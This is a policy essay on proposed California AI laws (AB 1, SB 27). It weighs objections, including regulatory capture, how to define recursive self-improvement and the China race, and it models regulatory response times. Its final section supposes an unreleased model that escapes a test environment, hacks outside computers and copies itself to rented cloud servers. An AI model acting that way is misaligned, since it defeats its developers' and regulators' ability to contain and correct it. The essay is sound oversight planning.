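Critics are likely to call these proposals regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The suspicion is reasonable, since a leading company that helps write the rules may well choose ones that it can afford to follow and its rivals can't. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn this accusation.

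Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, replies that AB 1 and SB 27 meaningfully restrict only leading developers and would disadvantage OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This answers the claim that the rules would crush start-ups, but not the whole objection. A cap on the share of computing power used for research still lets the company with the most chips use the most computing power for research. A challenger that has just passed $1 billion in spending would face the same percentage while still trying to catch up. SB 27 could therefore slow all the leaders while preserving their ranking. A cap on the absolute amount of computing power used for research would be fairer to the challenger. Barring officials from moving straight to the companies they regulate and requiring disclosure of private meetings would also reduce the risk of regulatory capture.

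Another objection is that a ban on recursive self-improvement must define it. Lorica asks whether it includes a coding agent that improves part of the training process, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. The governor's definition is a model that can design its successor "without human input". Read literally, that would not cover a company where AI does all the work and one engineer approves the result. SB 27 partly avoids the problem by limiting computing power and time, which can be measured. It still has to define AI research, and Lifland and colleagues think its wording on the waiting period may be too vague to enforce. A start-up could also do the research with a large developer's newest model and pass on what it learned.

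The disagreement about China is more about how long a slowdown should last than whether to have one. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead. He therefore wants to pause as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. In August, Lifland and colleagues had argued that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and less to steal. That is plausible for companies that follow the American leaders closely, but it doesn't apply to methods they develop themselves. A four-month delay is probably still defensible despite the concern about China. A delay of several years would need an agreement with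 China, which a California law can't provide.

Other critics would rather rely on existing law. Lorica would by default regulate AI where people use it, through each industry's rules. This has advantages for a medical or financial product, because the regulator already knows the field and has powers over the seller. It works badly for a model that a company uses only to build its next model, since no hospital or bank is involved and no industry regulator is watching. Industry rules and the new proposals therefore largely deal with different dangers.

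Congress might block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Newsweek describes a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act that would do this, but nobody had formally introduced it by early December. If it passed without equivalent federal powers, California could lose its emergency orders and waiting period before officials had used either. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that California lawmakers have proposed a further restriction, a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

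### One trigger from start to finish

Suppose a future California law covers cases where a company's unreleased model escapes from a test environment and breaks into outside computers. The escape alone would oblige the company to report it, isolate the model and keep all the logs. If evaluators then found that the model scored above a published level on a hacking test, the emergency office could halt its use for 60 days, except in sealed tests.

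The table compares this with a state that has SB 53's reporting deadline but has to make a new rule before it can restrict a model. The reporting times come from SB 53 and AB 1. The other figures in the "without" column come from the hypothetical regulator described at the start, converted into days. The rest are guesses, so the totals are only illustrative.

| Step | Days without the reforms | Days with them | Days saved | What saves the time |
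|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company reports the escape | 15 | 1 | 14 | A shorter deadline |
| Evaluators confirm the ability | 60 | 14 | 46 | Evaluators already inside, with tests prepared |
| The state issues an order | 270 | 7 | 263 | A pre-authorised power |
| The company complies | 120 | 3 | 117 | A rehearsed shutdown procedure |
| Total | 465 | 25 | 440 | |

In the original example, the danger arrived 12 months (about 360 days) after the warning. The state would act more than three months too late without the reforms, and about 11 months before the danger arrived with them. Even if the whole reformed process took ten times as long as assumed in the table, the state would still act in time.

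Of these reforms, the pre-authorised power saves the most time. Without it, but with the other reforms in place, the response takes 288 days in total. That is soon enough if the danger takes 360 days to arrive, but too late if AI advances twice as fast and the danger arrives in 180. The total is 142 days without a rehearsed shutdown, 71 without evaluators inside the company, and 39 with the old reporting deadline. The 288-day figure assumes that making a rule takes nine months, and a state that had to pass a statute instead could easily take longer.

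The order would lapse after 60 days unless the office published new evidence, and the company could ask for a hearing in the first week. If the alarm proved false, the company would lose about two months' use of one model. If the model was dangerous, evaluators would have that time to find out what it had done and whether better safeguards would be enough.

None of this helps if the company doesn't notice the escape. If the model copied itself to rented computers on the first night, even 25 days would be too long, and an order to the developer would not stop the copy. The state would also need the power to order the cloud provider to shut the copy down, and a way to reach the provider by phone at night.
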